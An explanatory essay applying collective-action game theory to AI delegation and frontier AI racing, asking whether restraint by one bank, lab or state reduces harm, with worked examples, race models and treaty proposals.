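# Many-Player AI Delegation Dilemmas and Whether Restraint by Some Can Work

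## How the number of players changes the choice to delegate

Firms, governments and private people are handing AI systems a growing number of decisions that people used to make or check. Delegating tends to benefit whoever does it, since software is cheaper than staff and can run at all hours, but part of the harm falls on others. If few people still check what the systems decide, the whole society gets worse at noticing and correcting mistakes, which also hurts people who never delegated anything. In a many-player AI delegation dilemma, every actor gains by delegating, whatever the others do, yet all of them would be better off if nobody did. Most of the theory predates these AI systems and comes from economists and sociologists who wrote about lobbying, whaling and shared computers. Its conclusions depend heavily on how many actors there are and how the harm spreads among them.

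In an invented example, a bank that lends to small businesses uses an AI model to recommend which applications to approve, and a loan officer reads each recommendation and signs or refuses. The bank is a *principal*, meaning a firm, state or person that decides how much to hand over to AI systems. Dropping the officer and letting the model approve loans by itself would be *delegation*. Keeping the officer, and paying a salary that competitors have stopped paying, would be *restraint*, a term that also covers a company developing AI more slowly than it could. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that firms that keep strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that don't, and they expect that pressure to erode human influence over the economy.

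When a bank delegates loan decisions to an AI model, it bears the losses from bad loans itself and will have considered them before deciding. It has much less reason to consider the wider effects, which are that fewer people anywhere can judge a loan without the model and that many lenders make the same mistake in the same month.

### The basic game

Suppose there are N identical banks. A bank that delegates gains g but also causes a total harm of h, which is split equally among all N banks, including itself. So each act of delegation harms every bank by h/N.

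A bank that delegates gains g and loses h/N, so it delegates if g is larger than h/N. The other banks' choices affect its payoff by the same amount whether or not it delegates, so they don't change which option is better for it. If all N banks delegate, each gains g and loses h/N for every bank that delegates, or h in total. Each ends up with g − h, compared with zero if none had delegated, so all of them do better if they all restrain when h is larger than g.

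If g = 3 and h = 5, a single bank that has the market to itself would gain 3 and bear 5 by delegating, so it keeps its loan officers. With two banks, each would gain 3 and bear only 2.5 from its own delegation, so both delegate and each finishes at −2. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example in game theory of a situation where each player does best by letting the other down, but both are worse off when both do it.

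With ten banks, the temptation to delegate is stronger, because each bank gains 3 and bears just 0.5 of the harm it causes. Every bank again ends up at −2. Delegating becomes the better choice for each bank once N exceeds h/g, here about 1.7, so the outcome worsens only in the step from one bank to two. Adding more banks raises the fine a regulator would need to reverse the choice, from above 0.5 for two banks to above 2.5 for ten. A fine of 3 would be enough for any number of banks.

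The example assumes that banks bear all the harm, which favors restraint by a single bank. If some of the harm falls on borrowers or the general public, a single bank holds back only when it bears more than 60% of the total. Below that share, multiple banks would have no reason to agree on restraint either, since as a group they would be gaining at other people's expense.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models AI adoption with the same division by N, though it concerns layoffs rather than delegated decisions. A firm saves s on each task it automates. The worker who loses the job spends less, so the sector's N firms together lose ℓ in sales, but the firm that automated the task loses only ℓ/N. It automates when s exceeds ℓ/N, which is the same as N exceeding ℓ/s. A monopolist bears the whole loss, so it automates only as far as suits the industry. If s is between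 ℓ/N and ℓ and every task is equally easy to automate, competing firms replace their entire workforce and all end up poorer, which is the prisoner's dilemma again.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let tasks get progressively harder to automate. Over much of the range, the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly grows in proportion to 1 − 1/N. Two firms are enough for half the maximum gap and ten for nine tenths of it, so most of the effect of competition comes from the first few competitors. Cheaper AI makes the problem worse because it raises s and lowers the number of firms needed for the trap. In the banking game, a rise in g also lowers the number of banks needed, and two are enough once g is more than half of h.

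The division by N carries over to lost human control, but the accounting is less reliable. Lost sales show up in a firm's books, whereas no one charges a bank for the public's declining ability to judge a loan.

### Olson's argument, and the member who can act alone

The general argument that group size affects cooperation goes back to the economist Mancur Olson. His *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) examines why people with a shared interest so often fail to act on it. Each contributor bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a fraction of the benefit, and that fraction shrinks as the group grows. A self-interested member of a large group therefore contributes nothing unless something besides the shared benefit makes it worthwhile, such as compulsion or a reward only for contributors.

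He made an exception for what he called a privileged group, in which some member has so much at stake that it is better off providing the whole benefit alone than going without. The exception matters for AI because the principals are so unequal. In the banking game, suppose one bank bears a share F of the harm it causes, h, instead of 1/N. It restrains if F × h exceeds g, its gain from delegating. With g = 3 and h = 5, that means a share above 60%. A bank that bears 70% loses 3.5 by delegating and gains 3, so it keeps its officers even if two hundred small lenders dismiss theirs. The choice depends on whether the bank's share of the harm exceeds g/h, and not on size alone, since a big bank also gains more from delegating. The bank that restrains gives up that gain, while the small lenders benefit from its restraint and go on delegating.

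*The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) reviews the dispute over Olson's claim about group size and calls the claim "either tautological or wrong" as a general rule. Oliver and Marwell accept it only when the cost of the shared good rises in proportion to the number of people who share it. In their example, members of a university department buy computer terminals for common use at $500 each. A department of ten needs five terminals, and a department of a hundred needs fifty. A buyer who cares only about her own access would have to value that access at more than $5,000 in the small department and $50,000 in the large one.

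Other goods cost the same however many people use them, and a bigger group is more likely to get them. Oliver and Marwell give the example of a computer centre that wants a connection to an international network, where one user in a hundred has both the interest and the money to pay for it. A centre with ten users has about a 10% chance of including such a person. With a hundred users the chance is about 60%, and with a thousand it is nearly 100%.

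A bank's restraint is like the terminal if the harm it avoids would have been divided among the banks, so that each bank's share shrank as their number grew. If every bank would have suffered the full harm, its restraint is like the network connection.

Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, give another exception to Olson's argument. In their model, groups lobby against each other for a prize. If the cost of effort rises at least as fast as the square of effort, larger groups are more effective even when members have to divide the prize, because the total cost is lower when many people each do a little than when a few do a lot. A bank that keeps officers on its riskiest loans and removes them from the rest may be closer to this model than to the all-or-nothing choice in the game, although the model is about lobbying and the comparison is only rough.

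### How many must restrain before restraint pays

Schelling (1973) began *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with ice hockey players who went bareheaded because the others did. One of them told *Newsweek* that if the league required helmets, everybody would wear them and nobody would mind. That would be a *common rule*, a limit that binds every competitor at once. The paper also helps work out what a group can do when there is no league to impose one.

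Schelling defined k as the smallest number of players who, by restraining themselves while everyone else carries on, end up better off than if nobody had shown restraint. He called a coalition of this size viable, so k is the size of the *minimum viable coalition*.

For the banks it takes a few lines to derive. Suppose m of the N banks restrain. The other N − m delegate, and each restrainer loses (N − m) × h/N. If everybody had delegated, each bank would have lost h − g. The restrainers are ahead when

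(N − m) × h/N < h − g

which simplifies to m > gN/h. So k = gN/h, and with ten banks, g = 3 and h = 5, it is six.

If six banks restrain themselves, each loses 2, because each of the four delegators reduces each restrainer's payoff by 0.5. They would have lost the same amount if every bank had delegated. Schelling's definition requires a real gain, so a seventh bank must join them, which reduces the loss to 1.5. The three banks that still delegate finish 1.5 ahead. Schelling had this in mind when he described the members of such a coalition as "resentful of the free riders". Any one of the seven would also do better by leaving the coalition, which is a separate problem from whether the seven gain by acting together.

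### When each act costs everyone a fixed amount

In the game so far, k is always 60% of the banks, so it rises with the number of banks. In a version with one assumption changed, fraudsters practise on every unsupervised loan model and then use what they learn against all the banks. Each act of delegation then costs every bank a fixed amount c, however many banks there are.

A bank now delegates when g exceeds c, and N has no bearing on it. If everyone delegates, each bank finishes with g − Nc. With m restrainers, each of them loses (N − m) × c, against Nc − g in the free-for-all. The Nc cancels, which leaves m > g/c. So k = g/c, a fixed number however many players there are. With c = 0.5 the ten-bank game is the same as before, and every other size is different:

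| Number of banks | k when the banks share h = 5 | Each bank's result if all delegate | k when each act costs every bank c = 0.5 | Each bank's result if all delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (1.2, rounded up) | −2 | no dilemma | +2 |
| 10 | 6 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| 100 | 60 | −2 | 6 | −47 |
| 1,000 | 600 | −2 | 6 | −497 |

When the banks share the harm, adding banks reduces each one's responsibility but leaves the final loss unchanged, so more players make restraint harder. When each act does a fixed amount of harm, a delegating bank always does itself 0.5 in harm, however many others there are, and the total grows as more banks delegate. In this second case, a seven-member coalition gains from restraint whether it has three competitors or a thousand. Anyone who cites the number of AI companies or states as a reason for despair or hope is therefore assuming something about how the harm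 spreads.

Theorists disagree about which assumption is normal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* gives the usual account, in which the benefit of a contribution is split more ways as players join, so the incentive to defect grows. It also gives Brennan and Brooks's reply that the incentive grows with the number of *cooperators*, not the number of players, because each extra unit of a public good is worth less than the last.

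In some laboratory experiments relevant to the fixed-cost version, subjects either keep their money or pay it into a pool, and each unit in the pool returns a set fraction to every member of the group. That fraction corresponds to c/g. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism* summarises the results of Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), who found that, at a return of 0.3, groups of 40 and 100 provided the shared good more efficiently than groups of 4 and 10. At a return of 0.75, group size made no significant difference. One reason, suggested by the formula for k, may be that at 0.3 contributors come out ahead only if at least four people contribute, which is the whole of a group of 4 but only 4% of a group of 100.

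*The Logic of Collective Action Revisited* describes similar experiments with up to a hundred subjects. Large groups, in which one person's contribution had almost no effect, did as well as small groups, in which it had a much larger effect, though small changes in the return mattered a great deal. So people in large groups are more willing to contribute than Olson's theory predicts. This finding from experimental subjects may not apply to a bank, which answers to shareholders who will ask about the gain of 3 it passed up.

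Real cases can also fall outside both halves of the table, as Schelling showed with ships:

- Shipowners who want a lighthouse need enough contributors to spread its cost thinly. If the light is worth the same to each of them however many others use it, k stays put as the fleet grows.
- With whaling, what matters is the number who stay outside. If enough vessels hunt without limit, no number of restrained whalers gains by holding back.
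- In a harbour that clogs with more than 40 vessels, owners might agree to sail only a third of the time. Among 100 owners, 90 must join, which puts 30 of their vessels on the water beside 10 unrestrained ones. Among 120 owners all 120 must join, so twenty more owners mean thirty more members. Beyond 120 the scheme can't work at all.

Lending probably has something of the whaling problem, since a borrower whom one bank keeps waiting for a human signature can apply to another.

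### Gaining from restraint and preventing the harm

In the example of a hundred banks with c = 0.5, if seven banks restrain, each of the seven finishes at −46.5 instead of −47. Their coalition is viable but achieves almost nothing, because the other 93 banks still delegate. Schelling's k only determines whether a group has a selfish reason to restrain together. The smallest group whose restraint is enough to prevent the harm is the *minimum effective coalition*. In this version of the game, it consists of all hundred banks, because every delegation adds 0.5 to the harm.

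A coalition can be large enough to prevent a harm worth preventing and still lose by restraining. Suppose there are ten banks, and the craft of judging loans survives as long as three of them employ people who practise it. Each bank still gains 3 by delegating, but loses 2 if the craft dies out. Three banks can keep the craft alive by giving up 9 in total, which spares the ten banks a combined loss of 20. But each of the three gives up 3 to avoid a loss of 2, so no coalition of any size gains by restraining unaided.

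Schelling noticed a milder case, in which the number of restrainers that would be best for the whole group is smaller than k. Those who restrain then lose out unless somebody compensates them. In the example, the seven banks that keep delegating could compensate the three restrainers, because the seven gain 14 between them and the restrainers lose 3.

The effect of restraint depends on how separate acts of it combine. In the basic game they add up steadily, so each bank that keeps its officers removes the same amount of harm. Preserving the craft of judging loans requires a threshold level of restraint, below which restraint does no good and above which more adds nothing. Sometimes one volunteer is enough, as when a single bank's careful human records expose a fault in a model everyone uses, but each bank would rather another kept them. In other cases restraint works only if nobody defects,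 as with an AI system so dangerous that one release anywhere does the harm. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) drew economists' attention to the extremes, in which either the smallest or the largest contribution decides how much everyone gets. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted the least free riding where the smallest contribution decides and the most where the largest does. Their experiments, in which subjects moved one after another, strongly confirmed this.

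This encouraging result may not apply to every case in which restraint works only if nobody defects, because a player who shirks in a weakest-link game spoils the result for himself too. The philosopher Philip Pettit, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, worried about a holdout who keeps his weapons after everyone else disarms. That holdout profits and leaves the others worse off than if nobody had disarmed.

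People who argue about restraint in AI disagree largely over which of these situations they are in. Some think restraint by a single actor achieves little, because competitors will carry on and only a common rule changes the outcome. Others think restraint by a few large actors is enough, since those actors bear much of the harm or account for much of the activity. A third group thinks an actor should restrain itself without waiting for the others.

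## The case that restraint by one actor achieves little

Suppose one of the ten banks keeps its loan officers while the other nine dismiss theirs. Each bank that delegates still gains 3 and causes 5 in harm, which all ten share equally, so the total harm falls from 50 to 45. The nine each finish at −1.5 instead of −2, and the bank that held back finishes at −4.5. It is 2.5 worse off than if it had delegated, and its restraint removes only a tenth of the harm, with nine tenths of that benefit going to its competitors.

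This is *unilateral restraint*, meaning restraint by one principal with no assurance that others will follow. People who consider it close to useless tend to think that even this calculation overstates its benefit. They expect the nine competitors to take the tenth bank's customers and delegate those decisions too, which would erase the small reduction in harm. The bank would also shrink and lose whatever say it had in how the industry uses AI. They conclude that only a common rule would change the outcome.

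Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a version of this argument about its own industry in June 2026. In the company's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. Another lab would become the front-runner, and the wider deliberation they want still wouldn't happen. They add that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up. For a pause to achieve much, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. That is hard because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and a lab that secretly continued might take the lead. Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so.

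*Anthropic calls for global freeze in AI development* (2026), a news agency report in The Straits Times, says the company warned that rivals "would simply race ahead" of a lone pauser. That wording is the agency's, and it is stronger than Anthropic's own text, which claims only that the front-runner would change. The report also mentions critics in the industry and the White House who see the company's warnings as a strategy for slowing its rivals. The argument deserves some suspicion when Anthropic makes it, because it excuses the company from acting alone, although Anthropic did delay a training run on its own in November 2026. The argument could still be right, and economists with no lab to defend have reached similar conclusions.

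### What happens to a firm that holds back

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement will eventually all be replaced by people who don't. A bank needs years to train a loan officer but can copy a loan model for the price of the computing power, so a bank that delegates can grow much faster, and investors will prefer it. Human labor also comes with taxes and regulations that have few equivalents for software.

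They also describe a pressure they call anticipatory disinvestment. Once people expect machines to take over a kind of work, fewer of them train for it and fewer firms pay for the training. The bank that kept its officers would then struggle to replace those who retire. Even if its managers stayed committed to restraint, the other banks' choices would make that restraint more expensive each year.

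If that happens, the tenth of the harm that the bank removed comes back once its customers have moved elsewhere. But Kulveit and colleagues support this only with reasoning and give no examples of firms that kept human oversight and failed. They also treat oversight mainly as a cost. A bank whose officers catch mistakes that the models miss might keep its customers for a long time, perhaps long enough for a common rule to be adopted.

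Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a pessimistic result without assuming that a firm that holds back goes out of business. In their model of AI layoffs, a firm's most profitable rate of automation doesn't depend on what its rivals do. When firms automate only some tasks, that rate is higher than the rate that would be best for them jointly, and the gap grows with the number of firms. If AI costs 30% as much as a worker, and under some further assumptions about what laid-off workers earn and spend, firms in a market with many competitors automate at twice the jointly best rate. The doubling holds only if AI is hard enough to install that no firm automates every task.

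If one firm in this model cuts its automation to the jointly best rate, the others carry on as before. With N firms, the industry's excess automation therefore falls by 1/N, or by half with two firms and a tenth with ten. The firm that holds back loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and forgoes the savings that would have offset the loss. Talking doesn't help either, because automating is more profitable whatever the others do, so a firm that has agreed to hold back still does better by breaking its word. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine, only a tax on each automated task, equal to the loss it causes other firms, fully corrects the problem.

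The result depends on laid-off workers ending up with less money. If they moved into better-paid jobs, automation would raise the industry's sales, firms would automate too little, and a firm that held back would do harm. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that workers will make such moves soon, because those displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting drops in earnings.

### Races in which only the winner's caution counts

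Most formal work on AI competition deals with the speed of development rather than the delegation of decisions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. A careful team in this model is worse off than a careful bank, because its care protects people only if it wins, and being careful makes it less likely to win.

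Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI, and a disaster follows with probability 1 − s. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. Against that, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when

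s = µ/(en)

so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), as long as µ is less than en. With µ and e both equal to 1, that is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 90% for ten.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team seldom wins in a large field. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five. This happens only when skill counts for much more than cutting corners. When skill counts for little, extra teams raise the risk in this version too.

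*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more firms shifts more of the total to speed and makes catastrophe more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they all race even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy summary (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

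*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains an even bleaker version of this argument. The loss from a catastrophe appears in every player's payoff, so it cancels out of the condition that determines when each player deploys its system, and a worse catastrophe would not delay anyone's deployment.

This is probably the strongest argument for futility, but it assumes that a catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a given lab goes ahead, which the lab's managers could question. The harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the lab's calculation only if that is true. If three labs are racing and each adds to the danger, a lab that stays out makes a catastrophe less likely, and that difference stays in its calculation. A small lab far behind the leaders may well be entitled to ignore that difference.

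The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also gives a reason to doubt that restraint by one actor is futile. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down in response, and all of them may end up better off. Rivals must believe the commitment, so a press release is not enough. Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms may call for regulation out of self-interest, since a rule for everyone relieves each of them of the pressure to keep up. A company can therefore ask for a common rule while racing without hypocrisy.

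Rivals don't always want to be first. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can produce a race to the bottom, especially when firms' technologies are similar, but that it can also make firms wait too long, because each would like to learn from the others' experiments. They study when firms deploy a technology, which resembles delegation more than a race to invent something does. A bank that lets others try unsupervised lending first is free-riding, but it also keeps its loan officers while it waits.

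### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

None of these results shows how much one lab can achieve. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Gan (2026), quantifies this with a model of a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate the engineering work of machine learning and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of every lab.

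Gan measures the danger as a cumulative hazard because hazards, unlike probabilities, can be added up over months and across labs. A hazard of 0.12 corresponds to an 11% probability of catastrophe, and a hazard of 1.39 to 75%. The value of a month, V, is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. Delay lets safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability arrives, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer. Over the relevant range of his main case, V is larger when the labs are moving faster.

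A common rule that slows all the labs together should keep slowing them until V falls to r, the monthly discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25%. A month's delay postpones everyone's profits by a month and costs them nothing else, since some lab will win the market anyway. Labs that choose separately stop slowing much earlier, at the point where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB)

The right-hand side is the hurdle that a month of delay has to clear before a racing lab will accept it.

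The term Nr appears because a lab that slows down alone bears the full loss from delaying its own profits but removes only its own share of the hazard, one Nth of the total. A month of delay must therefore remove N times as much hazard to be worthwhile. For three labs, the threshold is 0.75% a month.

The remaining term comes from the competition for commercial leadership. Π is the prize for the lab that wins, and B is what each lab is worth without the prize if there is no catastrophe. The fraction Π/(Π + NB) is the share of the industry's value that the labs are competing for. Gan sets it at one half for three labs, which makes the prize three times B. N − 1 is the number of rivals a lab can take the prize from, and κ measures how much a head start helps. At Gan's value of 0.075 a month, a lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins with a probability of 55%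 instead of 33%. The term is therefore 0.075 × 2 × ½, or 7.5% a month, which is ten times Nr.

An extra lab makes the prize a smaller part of the industry's value, but it also adds a rival to beat, and the extra rival has the larger effect:

| | Nr (% a month) | Contest (% a month) | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
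| Three labs under a common rule | – | – | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 81% |

Four labs would go faster still if they could, but 95% is everything left over after safety research.

The table assumes that four labs working at a given pace are together as dangerous as two, so each lab is responsible for less of the hazard as others join. The banking game in which all the banks split a harm of 5 rests on the same assumption. Gan also tries the alternative, in which every lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. By his formula, the hurdle is then 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. Beyond three labs, additional competitors make each lab slightly more willing to slow down. Total risk still rises with every lab added in his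 calculations, which run from one lab to five, because a catastrophe can start in more places.

Gan calls his calibration illustrative, and its precise figures depend on assumptions. The 18-month race and the 75% probability of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose its value so that three labs would race at 50%, so the hurdle of 8.3% follows from an assumption about how fast labs race and isn't evidence for it. If racing at that pace carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead, the hurdle is only 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the probability by 21 percentage points rather than 69. If the probability is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. The surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have medians of 5 to 10%, although the answers aren't conditional on a takeoff at full speed.

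### One lab out of three

Gan then has one of the three labs slow to the pace of the common rule, which means almost stopping its capability research. The other two cut their research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if the rule bound all three labs, so one lab alone achieves 27% of the common rule's effect. The share is similar for milder restraint, at 28% if the lab slows to 5% and 30% if it slows to 10%.

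In Gan's model, restraint by one lab in three achieves 27% of the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the common rule would. This is close to the lab's share of the industry, so the effect is limited but not useless. The rivals respond in a way that reduces the risk further. If they had stayed at 50%, Gan's formulas would put the probability of catastrophe at about 61%, so the lab's own inactivity removes some 14 percentage points and the rivals' response removes another 4. The share is only 27% because the two remaining labs are still dangerous enough to make a catastrophe likely. Measured in cumulative hazard, the lone lab achieves about two fifths of what the common rule would.

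The price is high, though. The restrained lab finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from 33% to roughly 1%. Putting these numbers into Gan's payoff formula, the lab loses about a fifth of its expected value even after allowing for the better odds of survival, while the expected value of each rival more than doubles. A board of directors would notice. That is also why Gan expects a voluntary pledge on speed to fail even if every lab signs it, since any signatory would gain by speeding up again. (The White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety audits among six AI and chip companies, doesn't limit speed at all.)

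Whether rivals slow down when one lab does depends on the size of the prize. For small changes from an even race between N labs, they slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up if it is smaller. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the value Gan assumes, so a slight slowdown by one lab doesn't change the others' speed. With four it is 8, so at Gan's value the others would speed up if they weren't already at the limit. When one lab drops back, the others' chances of winning improve. In a small field, each rival then has a lot to lose, and a further head start adds proportionately less to what it already expects. In a crowded field, each rival is still unlikely to win, but its improved chance gives it a reason to try harder.

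If every lab in this model published its findings about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and Gan calculates that they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He doesn't expect the real world to match this, because labs publish late and keep some research to themselves, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. But the result suggests that the prize for leading is a large part of why one lab's restraint fails, and that measures to shrink the prize could make that restraint more effective.

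Gan's model doesn't address Anthropic's worry about the least cautious developer, because all its labs are equally careful. If the lab that slows down is the most careful of the three, the prize passes to labs that take more risks, and its restraint could achieve less than 27%, or even do harm. The gain could be larger if the most reckless lab slows down. Each lab in the model also chooses one pace and keeps to it, so a rival can't wait to see whether the restrained lab is serious before responding.

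The percentages don't apply to delegated decisions, where nobody has estimated anything like the value of a month, but both parts of the hurdle have counterparts in lending. A bank that keeps its loan officers counts only its own share of the harm it avoids, and it loses customers to the banks that delegate because its costs are higher. The simple banking game includes only the harm, so it understates what a bank would lose through restraint.

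### When one actor is enough to do the harm

Restraint by one actor achieves least when a single act by anyone else does all the damage, as releasing a very dangerous AI model might. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that restraint can fail in these cases even if nobody is selfish.

They consider a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone, and who each decide independently whether some act would do more good than harm. Suppose that it would in fact be harmful and that each actor has a probability p of wrongly concluding otherwise. All N of them get it right with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is

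1 − (1 − p)^N

If each actor independently has a 5% chance of misjudging a harmful act as worthwhile, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 14% with three actors and 64% with twenty. The risk grows with the size of the group because the most optimistic actor decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, the individual errors are larger, and four actors are enough to bring the probability to about 50%.

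The formula also shows how much one actor's restraint reduces the risk. If one of three actors rules out the act in advance, the chance that somebody goes ahead falls from 14% to just under 10%, a cut of about a third, much as in Gan's race. If one of twenty does so, the chance falls from 64% to 62%, a cut of about a thirtieth. Seventeen of the twenty would have to rule out the act to bring the chance back down to 14%.

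These numbers depend heavily on developers making independent judgments. AI developers read the same papers and hire from one another, so they probably tend to make the same mistakes. If their judgments were identical, the chance would stay at 5% however many developers there were. But the formula also leaves out private gain. A lab that stands to make money from a release will more easily persuade itself that the release is harmless, which raises p.

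The curse applies less to the slow loss of human oversight, because a bank that holds back removes its own small part of the harm whatever the most optimistic bank decides.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that actors in this position go along with the group, for instance by taking a vote or by demanding stronger evidence when more people could act. None of this requires a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where they agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. Because it bound everyone who mattered, it is an example of a common rule rather than of one laboratory holding back.

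The same arithmetic is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for a common rule. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when any one actor can block something that requires everyone's agreement. If twenty states must all ratify a treaty on AI, and each has a 5% chance of mistakenly judging it harmful, the treaty has a 64% chance of failing.

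## The case that a few large actors are enough

If only two states had to ratify that treaty instead of twenty, the chance of at least one mistaken rejection would fall to about 10%. Small agreements are easier to reach, and some people who work on AI policy think a small one would be enough. A few companies build the most capable AI models, two countries own most of the chips, and a government with a large market can set conditions for anyone who wants to sell there. If these people are right, the minimum effective coalition has very few members.

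Most of their proposals concern the speed of AI development. When a group of developers stops, it gains only as much time as the nearest outsider needs to catch up.

### How far behind the followers are

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips, and nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to work out where they go next. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's figures, puts the United States' share of the AI computing power acquired worldwide since 2022 at 72%, and its share of new capacity in the first half of 2026 at 78%. China has about 10% of the computing power. Its share of the chips is larger, about 18%, but more of them are weaker models, partly because of export controls. Other estimates are similar. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*,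 puts American computing power at roughly seven times China's, and *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts it at about nine times.

The lead in capability is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks at models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone with enough hardware can run them. For each one, he finds the date when a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several flagship open-weight models since 2024 were also two to six months behind at release.

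Estimates of the lead vary with what people measure. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's four-month estimate, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer lag on cybersecurity. Wang puts Chinese labs in general six to nine months behind American ones. The real lead may also be longer than Raschka's figures suggest because, as he notes, companies may reach a given score with private models well before they release a model.

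China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, yet it has a model that trails the best public ones by three months. This suggests that control over chips may not amount to control over AI. But followers probably learn a lot from the leaders' published work and released models, in which case they would also slow down if the leaders stopped.

### Treaties that start with a few states

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would start with the United States and China as the first members of the executive council that runs it. Other powerful states could join the council later, but Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say over amendments, so that the rules can change quickly. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that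 wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to make it safe.

The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. That ceiling is low, about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which could otherwise keep improving models trained below the ceiling.

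Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States and China alone would not prevent the harm. If only the United States paused, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They want a halt that could last for decades, so it has to cover every country. They claim the two largest powers could bring in the others by offering security and access to AI infrastructure to states that join, and by using sanctions or export controls against those that don't. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt a holdout's project. The plan's success therefore depends on whether the United States and China would be willing to enforce a common rule.

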